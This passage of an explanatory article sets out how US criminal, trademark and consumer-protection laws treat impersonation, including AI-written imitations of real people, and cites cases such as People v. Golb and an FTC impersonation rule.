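
Criminal law is a better fit for the message asking Marta's friend for $300. The federal wire fraud statute forbids using interstate electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in most cases. Prosecutors don't have to show that the writing resembled Marta's, that she is famous, that anyone was advertising anything, or even that the friend paid.

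Some state laws also cover deception that isn't about money. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation must be credible enough that another person would reasonably believe it. New York's criminal impersonation law covers people who pose as someone else to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud another person.

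New York prosecutors used that law against Raphael Golb, who had sent emails in the name of Lawrence Schiffman, a scholar of the Dead Sea Scrolls, in which "Schiffman" appeared to admit plagiarism. Golb argued that the emails were satire. In *People v. Golb* (2014), the state's highest court upheld convictions based on such emails, threw out some of the other charges, and accepted that damage to a person's reputation could be an injury under the law. Schiffman probably could not have used sections 50 and 51 against Golb, because Golb wasn't using his name commercially.

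Separate rules protect trust in officials and companies. Federal law makes it a crime to pose as a US government officer or employee and either act in that role or use it to obtain something valuable. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since April 2024 forbids posing as a government body or a business, including one of its officers. It could apply to an email that tells staff to pay a fake invoice and is written in the style of their company's finance director. In 2024 the commission proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals, which would include scammers who pose as relatives or friends.

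People who buy a work because of a false name may have their own claims. The D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* describes a fan's suit against Sony under California consumer-protection law, which alleged that someone else had sung songs on a posthumous Michael Jackson album. A buyer misled into buying an AI-written novel under a real author's name could try the same approach, and the author might sue for false endorsement under federal trademark law. If an invented quotation harms someone's reputation, that person may also have a defamation claim.

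All these laws depend on finding the person responsible, who may be anonymous or abroad. They also don't cover some imitations that the target would hate. Prosecutors could charge James Florence with cyberstalking no matter how well his chatbots wrote, because he used them to harass someone. But if Marta's ex-boyfriend built a chatbot from her old messages, labelled it as AI and talked to it alone, American publicity and fraud laws probably wouldn't let her stop him, because he wouldn't be deceiving anyone or selling anything.
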